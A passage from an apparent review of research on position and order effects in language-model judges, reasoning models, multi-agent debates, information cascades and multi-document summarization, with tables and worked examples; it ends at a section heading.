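*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) found almost no position effect in a large test of this kind, though its subject was whether a model behaves differently when its training uses ratings from a representative panel of people. GPT-5.2 ranked five models' answers to each of 3,000 questions about how an AI should behave. It ranked each set five times, in a new random order each time, for 15,000 rankings in all.

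The correlation between an answer's position in the prompt and its final rank was 0.047, so position accounted for about 0.2% of the variation in rank. With no order effect, each position would have produced the winner 20% of the time. The actual shares ran from 17.9% to 22.4%. That spread is too wide to be chance with so many rankings, but it is small.

These figures show that GPT-5.2 had little overall preference for any position. They don't show that its individual verdicts were stable, because opposing preferences cancel out. Sana and colleagues also measured how well the five rankings of each question agreed on the winner. Fleiss' kappa was 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With five candidates, that means two rankings named the same winner about 77% of the time. In the remaining comparisons, roughly 23%, the winner changed because of the new order or randomness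 between runs, and these two causes can't be separated without repeated runs of the same order.

A benchmark that Lech Mazur (2026) launched in April produced far worse results. Each model compared two lightly edited versions of the same story in both orders. The median model changed its choice in 45% of the pairs that the benchmark counts as decisive. GPT-5.4, a later release in the same series as the ranking study's judge, had the highest rate, 66%.

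A judge that can't tell the two versions apart and picks at random will change its choice half the time. A rate of 45% could therefore come largely from randomness, but the verdicts would still contain little information about the stories.

Randomness alone can't explain why GPT-5.4 changed its choice of story in 66% of pairs when the order was swapped, because without a position preference the expected rate is at most 50%. A judge changes its choice when it picks the same position both times. If it ignored the stories and picked one position 78% of the time, it would change its choice in 0.78² + 0.22² = 66% of pairs. GPT-5.4 must have had a substantial position preference on many of these pairs, though it need not have ignored the stories entirely.

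### Longer reasoning on matters of preference

Reasoning may help less when a question has no right answer. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families, on factual questions and on pairs of answers that people had already compared. Across several kinds of bias taken together, the reasoning models were more robust on the factual questions in particular. They also tended to prefer later options when judging.

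Their detailed results on human preferences favour reasoning more than that summary does. The table shows how often two DeepSeek models agreed with the human choice when it came first and when it came second.

| Set of answer pairs | DeepSeek-V3 (ordinary): first / second | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning): first / second |
|---|---|---|
| Emerton | 39% / 93% | 60% / 85% |
| Orca | 59% / 91% | 71% / 82% |
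| Py | 61% / 93% | 76% / 79% |
| Truthy | 59% / 79% | 73% / 78% |

The reasoning model had a much smaller gap on all four sets, though it still leaned towards the second answer on each. The results for a second pair of models were less clear. On the Emerton set, Llama 3.3 favoured the first answer by 25 points, while its reasoning version favoured the second by 11. On the Orca set, the gap grew from 3 points to 5.

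Wang and colleagues also found a weakness particular to the reasoning models, which became more likely to choose the later of two options when a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" was inserted between them. This is a salience effect, since the phrase adds no evidence, but it favours the later position. The researchers attribute the effect to training that rewards text resembling reasoning.

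*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated how smaller models trade off risk and reward from the options they choose. Step-by-step reasoning increased the estimated position bias in all four models tested, on a scale where zero means none. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63. In Qwen3-8B it went from 0.31 to −1.14, which is a larger bias in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B, but in their study step-by-step reasoning reduced its gap on MMLU from 6.6 points to 5.0, though the two measures aren't comparable in size.

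*More Thinking, More Bias* goes further and links longer reasoning to more position bias. This link doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes the bias, because hard questions could cause both. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models form a preliminary guess as soon as they read a problem, and tend to reflect for too long when their later reasoning conflicts with that guess. If option order influences the first guess, the questions with the longest reasoning could also be the ones where order matters most, even if the reasoning is harmless or helpful.

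An experiment that sets the amount of reasoning avoids this problem. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) gave models thinking limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens on the same questions, and recorded how much of each limit they used. It made 12,350 calls to seven models from four developers. It tested biases from irrelevant numbers and question framing, so it is only indirect evidence about order effects. No model became reliably less biased as it reasoned more, and no reasoning model was less biased than its non-reasoning counterpart.

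Longer reasoning may do little to remove order effects because it often doesn't change the answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) interrupted models at each step of their reasoning and made them answer immediately. On about half of the multiple-choice questions, the answer at every step was the same as the answer given without reasoning. If order had determined the answer to any of those questions, the reasoning did not correct it. But many of them may have been easy questions that the model would answer correctly whatever the order of the options.

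### Close calls

Perhaps greater capability removes order effects when an answer can be checked but not in close calls, which would reconcile these results. A simple model shows why this could happen even if a preference for the first position never weakened.

Suppose a judge compares two answers. Let d be the advantage that it sees in the better one, and b a fixed bonus for whichever answer comes first. The probability that it picks the better answer is

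1 ÷ (1 + e^−(d + b)) when that answer comes first, and

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(d − b)) when it comes second.

With b fixed at 0.5, the results are:

| Advantage d | Picks the better answer when it is first | Picks it when it is second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal answers) | 62% | 38% | 24 points |
| 1 | 82% | 62% | 20 points |
| 3 | 97% | 92% | 5 points |
| 5 | 99.6% | 98.9% | 0.7 points |

On factual questions, a more capable judge gives the right answer a larger advantage, so it falls in a lower row of the table. Its gap nearly vanishes there, even though its position preference, b, hasn't changed. When the two answers are equally good, greater capability doesn't change the judge's row, and only a smaller b can reduce the gap. The small gaps on MMLU and the high flip rates on near-identical stories could therefore come from the same position preference.

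A choice between meaningless labels is the extreme case of a close call because it has no right answer. Crow Tech, a small firm, tested such choices with 12,600 planned model calls for each version of its prompt, using models from 22 providers. The models took the first label 75.8% of the time, and 59.3% of the time when the labels were swapped. The labels themselves must have had some effect, but the average across the two orders is still 68% for the first position. Adding one sentence of context lowered the shares to 51.1% and 55.5%, so even a very weak reason to choose apparently removed most of the position preference.

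The ranking study had no answer key and almost no overall position effect, but it is a weaker counterexample than it appears because many of its comparisons were not close. The five models whose answers GPT-5.2 ranked were not all equally good, and the one without further training came last by a wide margin. The average Kendall correlation between rankings of the same question was 0.776, which means that two rankings put a given pair of answers in opposite orders about 11% of the time. The median model on the story benchmark reversed its preference 45% of the time, but the benchmark reversed the presentation order of every pair, whereas a random reshuffle reverses any given pair only half the time.

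Other results count against the reconciliation as stated. GPT-5.2's 20.8-point gap in Chinese came from questions with a definite right answer, as did the order effects that Paruchuri and colleagues found in two Gemini models on medical questions. Conversely, DeepSeek-R1 had a far smaller position gap than DeepSeek-V3 on human preferences, which have no right answer to check. The documentation for pairwiseLLM, a software package that uses models to compare pieces of writing, likewise describes some prompts that seem robust to order across several providers and reasoning settings. But its developers chose those prompts because they had done well in testing, so they are a favourable sample.

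Some of these cases make sense if order effects depend on how far apart the model rates the options, whether or not anyone could check the answer. A medical question has a right answer, but a model that can't answer it reliably may still rate the options about equally. Ok and colleagues found that a small gap between a model's top two options predicts flips, which supports this explanation. It would cover the Chinese result only if GPT-5.2 was much less certain of its answers in Chinese, and the position gap alone can't show that.

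The maths problems in Zhang and colleagues' study don't fit either version. They had checkable answers, but many of the errors came from solving a neighbouring problem. Close calls between two good answers can't explain those errors, which were failures to find the right text.

### A method that assumes order no longer matters

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula for combining several models' votes on the same question. The paper assumes that improvements in handling long texts have ended any bias towards earlier options, which amounts to assuming strict permutation invariance. The formula can therefore give each model a single weight based on its overall accuracy. With two options, a model with accuracy x gets a weight of ln(x ÷ (1 − x)).

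In an invented case where the assumption fails, a model is right 90% of the time when the correct answer comes first and 70% when it comes second. Its average accuracy is 80%, so each of its votes gets a weight of ln 4, or 1.39. But a vote for the first answer should get only ln(0.9 ÷ 0.3) = 1.10, because the model also votes that way 30% of the time when the second answer is correct. A vote for the second answer should get ln(0.7 ÷ 0.1) = 1.95.

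If two such models see the same order and vote independently, one for each answer, the formula gives a tie, but the correct calculation favours the second answer by 7 to 3. Ai and colleagues test their method on MMLU and on UltraFeedback, a collection of preference judgements. The evidence on close calls suggests that their assumption is safer for MMLU than for UltraFeedback.

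## The view that the procedure creates them, not the model

Unlike the first two views, a third attributes order effects to the procedure rather than the model: the order in which agents speak, what each one reads beforehand, and who makes the final decision. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) defend the strongest form of this view in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*. They argue that this arrangement determines how a group of agents behaves, and that larger or better-trained models will not remove the problem.

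### Information cascades

Order can decide an outcome even when everyone reasons perfectly and nobody prefers any position. *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) describes a classroom demonstration. An urn holds three balls, either two red and one blue or two blue and one red. Students take turns to draw a ball, look at it privately, put it back and announce which colour they think is more common. Each student hears the earlier guesses but sees only one ball.

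Suppose the two kinds of urn are equally likely, and a student whose evidence is evenly balanced announces the colour of their own ball.

1. The first student draws red. A red ball is twice as likely to come from a mostly red urn, so the odds are 2 to 1 for red, and the student says "red".
2. The second student also draws red and says "red".
3. The third student draws blue. Two red balls and one blue give odds of 2 × 2 × ½ = 2 to 1 for red, so the student says "red" anyway.
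4. The fourth student learns nothing from the third guess, which would have been "red" whatever the ball. The odds are therefore the same as they were for the third student, and the fourth also says "red" whatever they draw.

This is an information cascade. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) defines it as a situation in which an agent's best choice no longer depends on its own private information.

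If six students draw two red balls and four blue ones between them, all six say "red" when the red balls come first and "blue" when two blue balls come first. Anyone who saw all six balls together would say "blue" in either case.

Adding students doesn't solve this. The first two students both draw the right colour 4 times in 9 and both draw the wrong colour 1 time in 9. Otherwise their guesses cancel out and the next two students start again. In the long run, one class in five settles on the wrong colour. Nine students who pooled their draws and took the majority would be right 86% of the time, and a larger group would do better.

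In the standard model, which dates from 1992, a wrong cascade lasts forever unless new public information arrives, as *A Bayesian model of information cascades* (2021) explains. A student who shows the others a ball can therefore break the cascade. But *Information Cascades on Arbitrary Topologies* (2016) found that when players see too few of the others' guesses, more of them guess wrong, because each relies too heavily on a single ball.

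*Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves that language-model agents will herd in the same way if they update their beliefs as the theory assumes. Unlike the students, real agents usually read the same material, so an agent's "private information" is the judgement it would have reached alone. They also give reasons, which could reveal evidence that a guess alone would not.

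### Four roles in 24 orders

Bajaj and colleagues tested the procedural view on loan decisions. They invented 5,760 applications by combining every value of six attributes, such as income and credit score. Four agents assessed each application in the roles of consumer advocate, data scientist, regulator and risk manager. All four ran on the same model and differed only in their instructions. Each agent read the application and the earlier agents' assessments, and the last agent's decision was final.

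The researchers then changed only the order of the roles. Their appendix gives these approval rates:

| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% | 19.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% | 6.1 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% | 8.4 points |

The main text is inconsistent with this table. For the 3B model, it gives a range of 67% to above 95%, and later a spread of 59 points, which matches the appendix. The wider range is more credible because rates between 67% and 95% cannot have a standard deviation above about 15 points. For the 70B model, the main text gives a spread of 14 points in one sentence and more than 21 in another, and the standard deviation is consistent with either.

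Random variation between runs would produce a spread of about two points with 5,760 applications per order, so it can't explain ranges this wide. The ranges also understate how many decisions changed, since changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall approval rate. Based on the appendix figures, at least 59% of applications given to the 3B model got a different decision in the strictest order than in the most lenient one.

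Changing the order also changed which role made the final decision, so these figures do not isolate the effect of speaking early. But the approval rate seems to have varied more with who spoke first than with who spoke last. It was lowest when the risk manager spoke first and highest when the data scientist did.

Bajaj and colleagues argue that larger models make cascades worse. Agents using the 3B model agreed about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of errors, while those using the large models agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none. This agreement can't be entirely due to four copies of a capable model reaching the same judgement independently, because at least a fifth of the 70B model's decisions changed with the order. If the agents nearly always agreed within each order, some of them must have followed the earlier speakers on those applications.

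Yet the range across orders was about 59 points for the 3B model and only about 22 for the 70B model. This contradicts the paper's claim that sensitivity to order does not shrink with scale.

In a parallel version, the four agents worked without seeing one another's assessments, and a judge running on the same model combined them. Bajaj and colleagues report that this removed the variation entirely. Variation from speaking order was removed almost by definition, because the agents no longer spoke in turn. But the judge still read the four assessments in some order, and the experiment had only one parallel condition per model, so it doesn't show whether rearranging the assessments would have changed the judge's decisions.

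The 3B judge also approved 98.3% of applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores. With the same model, the sequential version approved 73% of low scorers and 88% of high scorers on average. A judge that approves nearly everyone is stable but useless to a lender. The 70B judge did much better, approving 75% of low scorers and 90% of high scorers. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that every arrangement has its own kind of failure, but they measured no comparable failure when the larger model combined independent assessments.

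### One strong agent and two weak ones

Bajaj and colleagues report approval rates for each order but not accuracy, so their results don't show which orders produced better decisions. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) used 798 multiple-choice questions from the benchmarks MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, SuperGPQA and AQuA-RAT. Each debate had two copies of a weaker model and one copy of a stronger one, and they tested ten such pairings of models from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral.

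The first agent answered alone, and every later agent read everything said so far. After four rounds, the majority answer became the final answer. The researchers ran each debate with the strong agent speaking first and again with it speaking last.

The strong agent's influence is the share of questions on which the debate ended on its original answer, counting only questions where the two models had answered differently when working alone and the debate ended on one of those answers. About 45% of the questions met both conditions.

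| | Accuracy | Strong agent's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 41.3% | – |
| Strong model alone | 62.3% | – |
| Debate, strong agent last | 66.4% | 58.8% |
| Debate, strong agent first | 68.8% | 79.8% |

Speaking first raised the strong agent's influence in all 40 combinations of model pairing and benchmark. Accuracy rose in 30 of them, fell in eight and stayed the same in two.

Accuracy changed far less than influence did. A 21-point rise on 45% of the questions means the strong agent's answer won on roughly nine more questions per hundred. The net gain was only about two correct answers per hundred, because the weak agents were right on some disputed questions and both sides were wrong on others.

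In one debate, the agents were asked what determines the standard dimensions of a key, the small metal part that locks a wheel to a shaft. Working alone, the strong model correctly chose the diameter of the shaft. In the debate, both weak agents first chose the thickness of the key, and the strong agent, speaking third, immediately agreed and gave reasons for their answer. No agent proposed the shaft's diameter, and all three kept the wrong answer. An agent's reasons do not reveal its private judgement if it has already abandoned that judgement.

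The strong agent was in the same position as the third student at the urn. Speaking last always meant speaking after two copies of the same model, so the experiment can't show how much influence the strong agent would lose by speaking after just one weak agent.

The effect on influence was smaller when the models were less evenly matched. On average, the strong model was 21 points more accurate than the weak one, and each further point of difference reduced the advantage of speaking first by about 0.4 points. This fits the idea that order matters most in close decisions, though the effect on accuracy did not shrink in the same way.

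Xu and colleagues also tried to restore the strong agent's influence while leaving it last. They told it to be less agreeable by challenging flaws in the others' reasoning and changing its answer only for strong counter-evidence. This raised its influence by 9.6 points and accuracy by 1.6 points. In the debate about keys, the strong agent now defended the correct answer, and both weak agents adopted it in the next round.

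Giving the strong agent more influence did not always improve accuracy. When the researchers also made the weak agents more agreeable, the strong agent's influence rose from 68.4% to 71.4%, but accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.2%, so the weak agents were evidently contributing something useful. The remedy also requires knowing which agent is stronger, and anyone who knows that could instead let it speak first, which gave slightly higher accuracy.

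### Why speaking first and being last on a list can both help

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, found an advantage for the opposite position. In their main comparison, ten agents first answered each question independently. Each agent then read the answers in a set order and revised its own, and the majority answer became the final answer. The researchers put the correct answers at the end of the list in an arrangement they call "Truth Last".

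This raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on logic puzzles from 41.2% to 64.0%. GPT-4o-mini gained 3.2 points on the same puzzles, and qwen-plus, which already scored 94%, gained nothing. The paper's figures and conclusions contradict a sentence in its text that putting the correct answers first worked best.

A further test used three questions, each with 40 right answers and 40 wrong ones. The outcome tended to favour whichever group came later in the list. Nobody can use Truth Last directly, because it requires knowing the correct answer. The researchers' substitute puts the answer with the most agreement last, and it improved accuracy by at most 9.6 points.

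The two experiments seem to conflict because Truth Last changed only the order in which agents read finished answers, while in Xu and colleagues' debates, order also affected what the agents wrote.

A hypothetical example shows how the same reading habit can produce both results. Three agents start with different answers, and each has a 70% chance of adopting the last answer it reads. Otherwise, it keeps its own. The table shows how many of the three final votes each agent's original answer receives on average.

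| Agent's position | Agents speak in turn | Agents answer independently, then read a list |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.19 | 0.30 |
| Second | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Third | 0.30 | 2.40 |

When the agents speak in turn, each agent after the first repeats the previous agent's answer 70% of the time. The third agent therefore gives the first agent's answer in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases, and that answer gets 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 = 2.19 votes on average. With a list, the first two agents each have a 70% chance of switching to the third agent's answer, which gets 1 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 2.40 votes on average. A strong recency effect in reading can thus favor the first speaker, because later speakers pass its answer on.

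The design of the debates also suggests that the opening mattered most. Strong–weak–weak and weak–weak–strong form the same repeating cycle, so from the second round on, each agent speaks after the same neighbour in both orders. The orders differ mainly in who opens the debate, but also at the end, where a strong agent that speaks last makes its final statement too late to affect the others' votes.

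Speaking first can also make an agent reveal more private information. *CalBench* (2026) measures how much private information agents give away when they negotiate meeting times. The first speaker often shaped the negotiation by proposing times or ruling them out. First speakers scored 4.71 on a measure of excess privacy loss, compared with 3.78 for later speakers, while the effect on schedule quality was small.

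### Herding without conversation

Agents can also influence one another without exchanging arguments. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents recommend songs from a list of 48 new ones. Each agent chose four titles, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. The researchers tested 13 models, each in populations made up only of that model.

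Agents in a control population did not see one another's choices. In 16 other populations per model, each with 720 agents, the agents saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. The titles appeared in random order in half of these populations and sorted by popularity in the other half.

Early choices had a lasting effect. For all 13 models, when titles were sorted, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than its popularity in the control did. When titles were in random order, this held for 12 of the 13. Parallel populations of the same model also ended up with different hits despite having the same songs and instructions.

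A preference for certain list positions can't explain most of this. In the control, where titles appeared in random order, most models chose about equally often from every part of the list. Herding also appeared when agents saw the counts beside randomly ordered titles. This supports the procedural view better than the loan experiment does, because early choices gained influence in models with little or no measured position preference.

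More capable models herded less. When titles were in random order, the non-reasoning models' recommendations moved 2.4 times as far from the control as the reasoning models' did. When titles were sorted, they moved 3.2 times as far. This conflicts with Bajaj and colleagues' claim that scale strengthens cascades. The results may differ because the loan agents read one another's arguments, which could become more persuasive as models improve, while the song agents saw only numbers. Neither experiment tests that explanation.

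Hashemi and colleagues also compared the models with people in a similar earlier experiment. Among people, popularity moved back towards the songs' underlying appeal in 15 of 16 populations, while the models showed no consistent correction. The comparison is rough, because the people listened to songs and downloaded them, whereas the models read lyrics. The songs have no correct ranking, so the experiment shows that early choices changed the outcome but not that they made it worse.

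### Debates that changed little

Speaking order can't matter much if agents rarely change their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models debate 50 opinion questions. Depending on the group, members kept their original option in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons between their first and last positions. When one member was secretly instructed to oppose another, the other changed its option only slightly more often, in 7.7% of cases compared with 6.4% without the instruction.

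However, every member of these debates answered independently before reading anyone else's answer, whereas only the first speaker did so in the debates that Xu and colleagues ran. One of Qian's measurements suggests this difference matters. When Qwen3.8-27B had seen only the question, it gave its chosen option an average probability of 45.9%. Before its next turn, when the text included its own answer, the average was 93.0%. Qian attributes the increase to the model having stated an answer, not to the debate.

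The stability may therefore also result from the procedure. But the members agreed strongly with most of one another's messages even without being told to be friendly, so there may have been little disagreement to resolve. Qian did not test different speaking orders.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) did vary the order and found almost no effect. In its system, a leader answers first and consults other agents, one at a time, only when it is unsure. Shuffling the other agents for every question gave an average accuracy of 86.9% on 500 maths problems, against 87.2% with the usual order. The difference amounts to one or two problems and is well within the variation between the shuffled runs.

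Yoa and colleagues call the system "permutation invariant", but they measured only its average accuracy, which can stay the same while individual answers change. The shuffle also left the leader in first place, and it made no difference on questions that the leader answered confidently alone. The result shows that the order of helpers mattered little in this system, but it doesn't establish the same for the order of speakers in general.

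A longer exchange may also weaken the first speaker's advantage. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) tested all six speaking orders for a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent. All three agents leaned further right in the opening statements and early rounds when the Republican spoke first, and further left when the Democrat did. After ten rounds, they ended in much the same positions whether a partisan or the neutral agent had opened. Their instructions to play a political role may have made them less likely to give way, as the instruction to be less agreeable did for the strong agent in the multiple-choice debates.

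### One procedure, different models

Changing the models can substantially change the size of the order effect, contrary to what the strongest form of the procedural view predicts. On SuperGPQA, speaking last instead of first cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's influence from 80% to 22% when it debated two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. With the same questions and rules, Gemini 3 Flash's influence fell only from 89% to 70% when it debated two copies of GPT-4o mini.

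The procedure determines whether one agent can see another's output before answering. How much that output influences the agent depends on the models involved and on whether the agent has already committed to its own answer.

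## Whether order changes what a summary or a combined answer says

In parallel combination, order can matter only through how the synthesizer reads the finished texts. Summaries and ensembles often take this form. An ensemble's answer can often be marked right or wrong, but a summary is harder to check because many different summaries of the same documents could be acceptable.

### Measuring a source's weight in a summary

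A summary has no answer key, so researchers measure how closely it resembles each of its sources. One comparison says little, because a summary may resemble one document more than another for reasons that have nothing to do with order. The useful comparison is between the same document in different places:

extra weight of first place = average similarity to a document when it comes first − average similarity to the same document when it comes later

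There are several ways to measure similarity. Suppose a source contains the sentence "The council voted to close the library".

*Lexical overlap* measures shared words. ROUGE-L, a standard measure, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. "The council voted to shut the library" shares six of the source's seven words, while "Councillors chose to shut the library" shares only three, although it means the same thing.

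*Semantic similarity* gives credit for paraphrase. BERTScore uses a small language model to represent each token as a list of numbers that depends on its meaning in context. It then matches each token with the most similar token in the other text:

precision P = average best match for the summary's tokens

recall R = average best match for the source's tokens

BERTScore = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

*Entailment* measures whether the source supports what the summary states. "The council voted to keep the library" shares six words with the source and would probably get a high BERTScore, but the source contradicts it. SummaC measures entailment with a model trained to recognise such contradictions and gives a score from 0 to 1.

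### The first of three news articles

*Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) applied all three measures to news about abortion. Ma collected 120 articles from American outlets and labeled each by hand as supporting abortion rights, opposing them or neutral. Ma then grouped the articles into 40 sets of three, each with one article of each kind, all of similar length. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized every set in all six possible orders, producing 240 summaries. Ma instructed the model to write a neutral overview of 150 to 220 words that fairly represented all sides.

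BERTScore favoured whichever article came first:

| Article's stance | First place minus second | First place minus third | Variation explained by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports abortion rights | 0.038 | 0.028 | 7.2% |
| Neutral | 0.027 | 0.028 | 7.1% |
| Opposes abortion rights | 0.024 | 0.021 | 3.8% |

All six gaps were statistically significant, while second and third place did not differ significantly from each other. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen score from first place would be higher than one from a later place between 61% and 68% of the time, compared with 50% if position made no difference. The summaries lean towards the first article overall, but many would not show it.

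Position had no statistically significant effect on ROUGE-L or SummaC. It explained at most 3.1% of the variation in ROUGE-L and 1.9% in SummaC. Ma describes a consistent trend across ROUGE-L and BERTScore, but the statistical tests support it only for BERTScore.

These null results are weak evidence that the facts in the summaries stayed the same. Ma's analysis treated the six scores for each article as if they came from different articles, so differences between articles added noise and made a small position effect harder to detect. The entailment score was also insensitive. Ma split each article into pieces, compared the summary with every piece and averaged the results. Any one piece would fail to support many statements in a fair overview of three articles, so the score would be low in every order.

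Ma's explanation is that the model adopts the vocabulary and line of argument of the first article. The study did not test this directly, and BERTScore can't confirm it because it gives a single number for a whole text. The three documents about a bridge from the earlier example show what such a difference could look like. With the official load limit first, a synthesizer might write:

> The bridge has a load limit of 40 tonnes, although the survey behind that figure used a faulty sensor and a new measurement gives 25 tonnes.

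With the new measurement first, it might write:

> A new measurement gives the bridge a load limit of 25 tonnes. The earlier figure of 40 tonnes came from a survey with a faulty sensor.

Both versions contain the same facts, and the documents support both. A hurried reader could still take a different number from each. Ma did not test whether readers notice or act on such differences, and the study covered one model and one topic.

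### Grouped inputs

Each of Ma's sets contained one article for each stance. In a longer list, many inputs may share a viewpoint or come from the same group of people, and software that sorts by source, region or date may place them together. A preference for early text then favours the whole group that comes first.

Olabisi and Agrawal (2024), in *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization*, studied order effects in summaries of tweets, using seven models that are now old. Each of the 25 topics had 90 tweets: 30 in African-American English, 30 in Hispanic-aligned language and 30 in White-aligned language. Each model summarized the tweets in a shuffled order and in three orders that grouped them by dialect, with a different group first each time.

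Olabisi and Agrawal measured the similarity between each summary and each group's tweets. Their fairness gap is the highest of the three similarities minus the lowest, so a gap of zero means the summary is equally similar to all three groups' tweets.

| Model | White-aligned first | African-American English first | Hispanic-aligned first | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
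| PRIMERA | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average of all seven | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

BART and PRIMERA, two small models built for tasks such as summarization, strongly favoured whichever group came first. Shuffling the inputs almost eliminated the gaps between groups. Writing quality stayed about the same in every order, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the problem.

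By contrast, Claude 3 Opus's summaries were closest to the White-aligned tweets and furthest from the African-American English ones in all four lists. This gap persisted wherever each group's tweets appeared, so order did not cause it and shuffling can't correct it. One possible reason for the gap is that the summaries used standard English, which may resemble the White-aligned tweets more closely whatever the summary covers.

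### Long lists of public comments

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), a study of how well models summarize public opinion, tested much longer lists and found no trend by position. For this test, the researchers collected 1,000 comments on American tariff policy and 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B summarized the first 500 comments on each topic, and then all 1,000. A separate model, trained on people's ratings of summaries, scored how well each summary represented each comment.

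The researchers averaged these scores over blocks of 20 neighbouring comments. The averages varied along the list but did not consistently rise or fall. The paper's introduction lists "order bias" among the weaknesses it identifies, but this test does not support that claim.

The test could have missed some effects. If only the first comment gained, and its score rose by 0.1, the average for its block would rise by 0.005. The researchers also describe no reshuffling, so each comment stayed in the same position, and any effect of position can't be separated from the effect of the comment's content. The scoring model's representativeness scores also had a correlation of only about 0.5 with people's ratings.

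Even a substantial primacy effect would barely change the overall balance of a long, well-mixed list. Suppose 300 of 1,000 comments oppose a policy, and a synthesizer gives the first 100 comments double weight. If the comments are in random order, opponents will have written about 30 of the first 100, and their share of the total weight will typically differ from the correct 30% by about 0.4 percentage points.

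If all the opponents come first, their share rises to (200 + 200) ÷ 1,100 = 36%. With three articles, doubling the weight of the first raises its share from 33% to 50%. The same preference can therefore have a large effect in a set like Ma's, a moderate effect in a grouped list and almost no effect in a long shuffled list.

Repetition also helps. Many people make similar points about tariffs, so a summary can represent a late comment well by reporting the same point from an early one, but this is less likely to help a rare view. In the same study, summaries were worse at representing people who thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap reached 0.08 on tariffs, compared with 0.001 to 0.002 between groups chosen at random. The order test averaged over all comments, so it doesn't show whether summaries represent a rare view better when it appears near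 the start of the list.

### A separate summary for each source

A synthesizer can also write a separate section on each source, but the order of the sources can still affect how much detail each section contains. Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs*, tested this with nine models that accept video. Each model received two or four short videos and wrote a summary of each one. The researchers rotated the videos so that each appeared once in every position, and measured how much of a human-written description each summary covered.

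For two videos, their measure of direction is

(C₂ − C₁) ÷ (C₁ + C₂)

where C₁ is the coverage of the video in first place and C₂ the coverage of the one in second. A negative score means primacy and a positive one means recency. On pairs of short household videos, GPT-5.4 scored −15%, which is what it would get by covering 46% of the first description and 34% of the second. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored +18% on the same pairs, a slightly larger preference in the opposite direction.

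These were the most extreme results for either model, and each came from only 27 groups of videos. With four household videos, both models scored about 2%, a slight lean towards later videos. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned towards later videos in all six of the four-video sets, while GPT-5.4 did so in four and leaned towards earlier videos in two. No general rule of primacy or recency fits all nine models.

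Lower coverage in the middle was more common. In 38 of the 54 combinations of model and four-video set, coverage was lower in the two middle positions than in the outer two. Most of these gaps were under three percentage points, and the paper gives no error bars, so a single small gap may be due to chance. The pattern was less clear in the two proprietary models, which had lower coverage in the middle in only 5 of their 12 combinations.

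Xu and colleagues found that the summaries of household videos that GPT-5.4 covered poorly when they came second were often vague rather than false. One mentioned workers near a concrete or plaster machine but not that they were making plaster. Another mentioned loose tyres at a pit stop but not that people were changing them.

Asking for longer summaries increased the middle videos' disadvantage on one set of household videos. It was 0.6 points with two sentences per video, 2.6 with four and 3.7 with six, counting only summaries that had exactly the requested number of sentences.

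An older result seems to point the other way. In *Revisiting Zero-Shot Abstractive Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models*, Chhabra, Askari and Mohapatra (2024) matched each sentence of a summary to the most similar sentence in the article, then compared which parts of the article a model and human writers used. Because the order of sentences in an article carries information, a focus on the opening would not strictly be an order effect, but the human summaries show whether that focus was justified.

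GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used roughly the same parts of the article as people did in three of the four collections tested. In the fourth, which required summaries of one or two sentences, the models drew heavily on the opening, while people drew on the whole article. Summaries that short have to leave out most of a long text. In the video test, even the shortest format required at least one sentence on every video, so the model never had to leave a video out.

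Without a fixed format, order can also affect whether an item appears at all. In *Characterizing Positional Bias in Large Language Models*, Schilcher, Karasin and colleagues (2025) asked models to describe each topic on a list and varied the order of the list. Position affected the structure and coherence of the descriptions, and some models rearranged or omitted topics. The effects varied by model and topic.

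### Putting the strongest answers last

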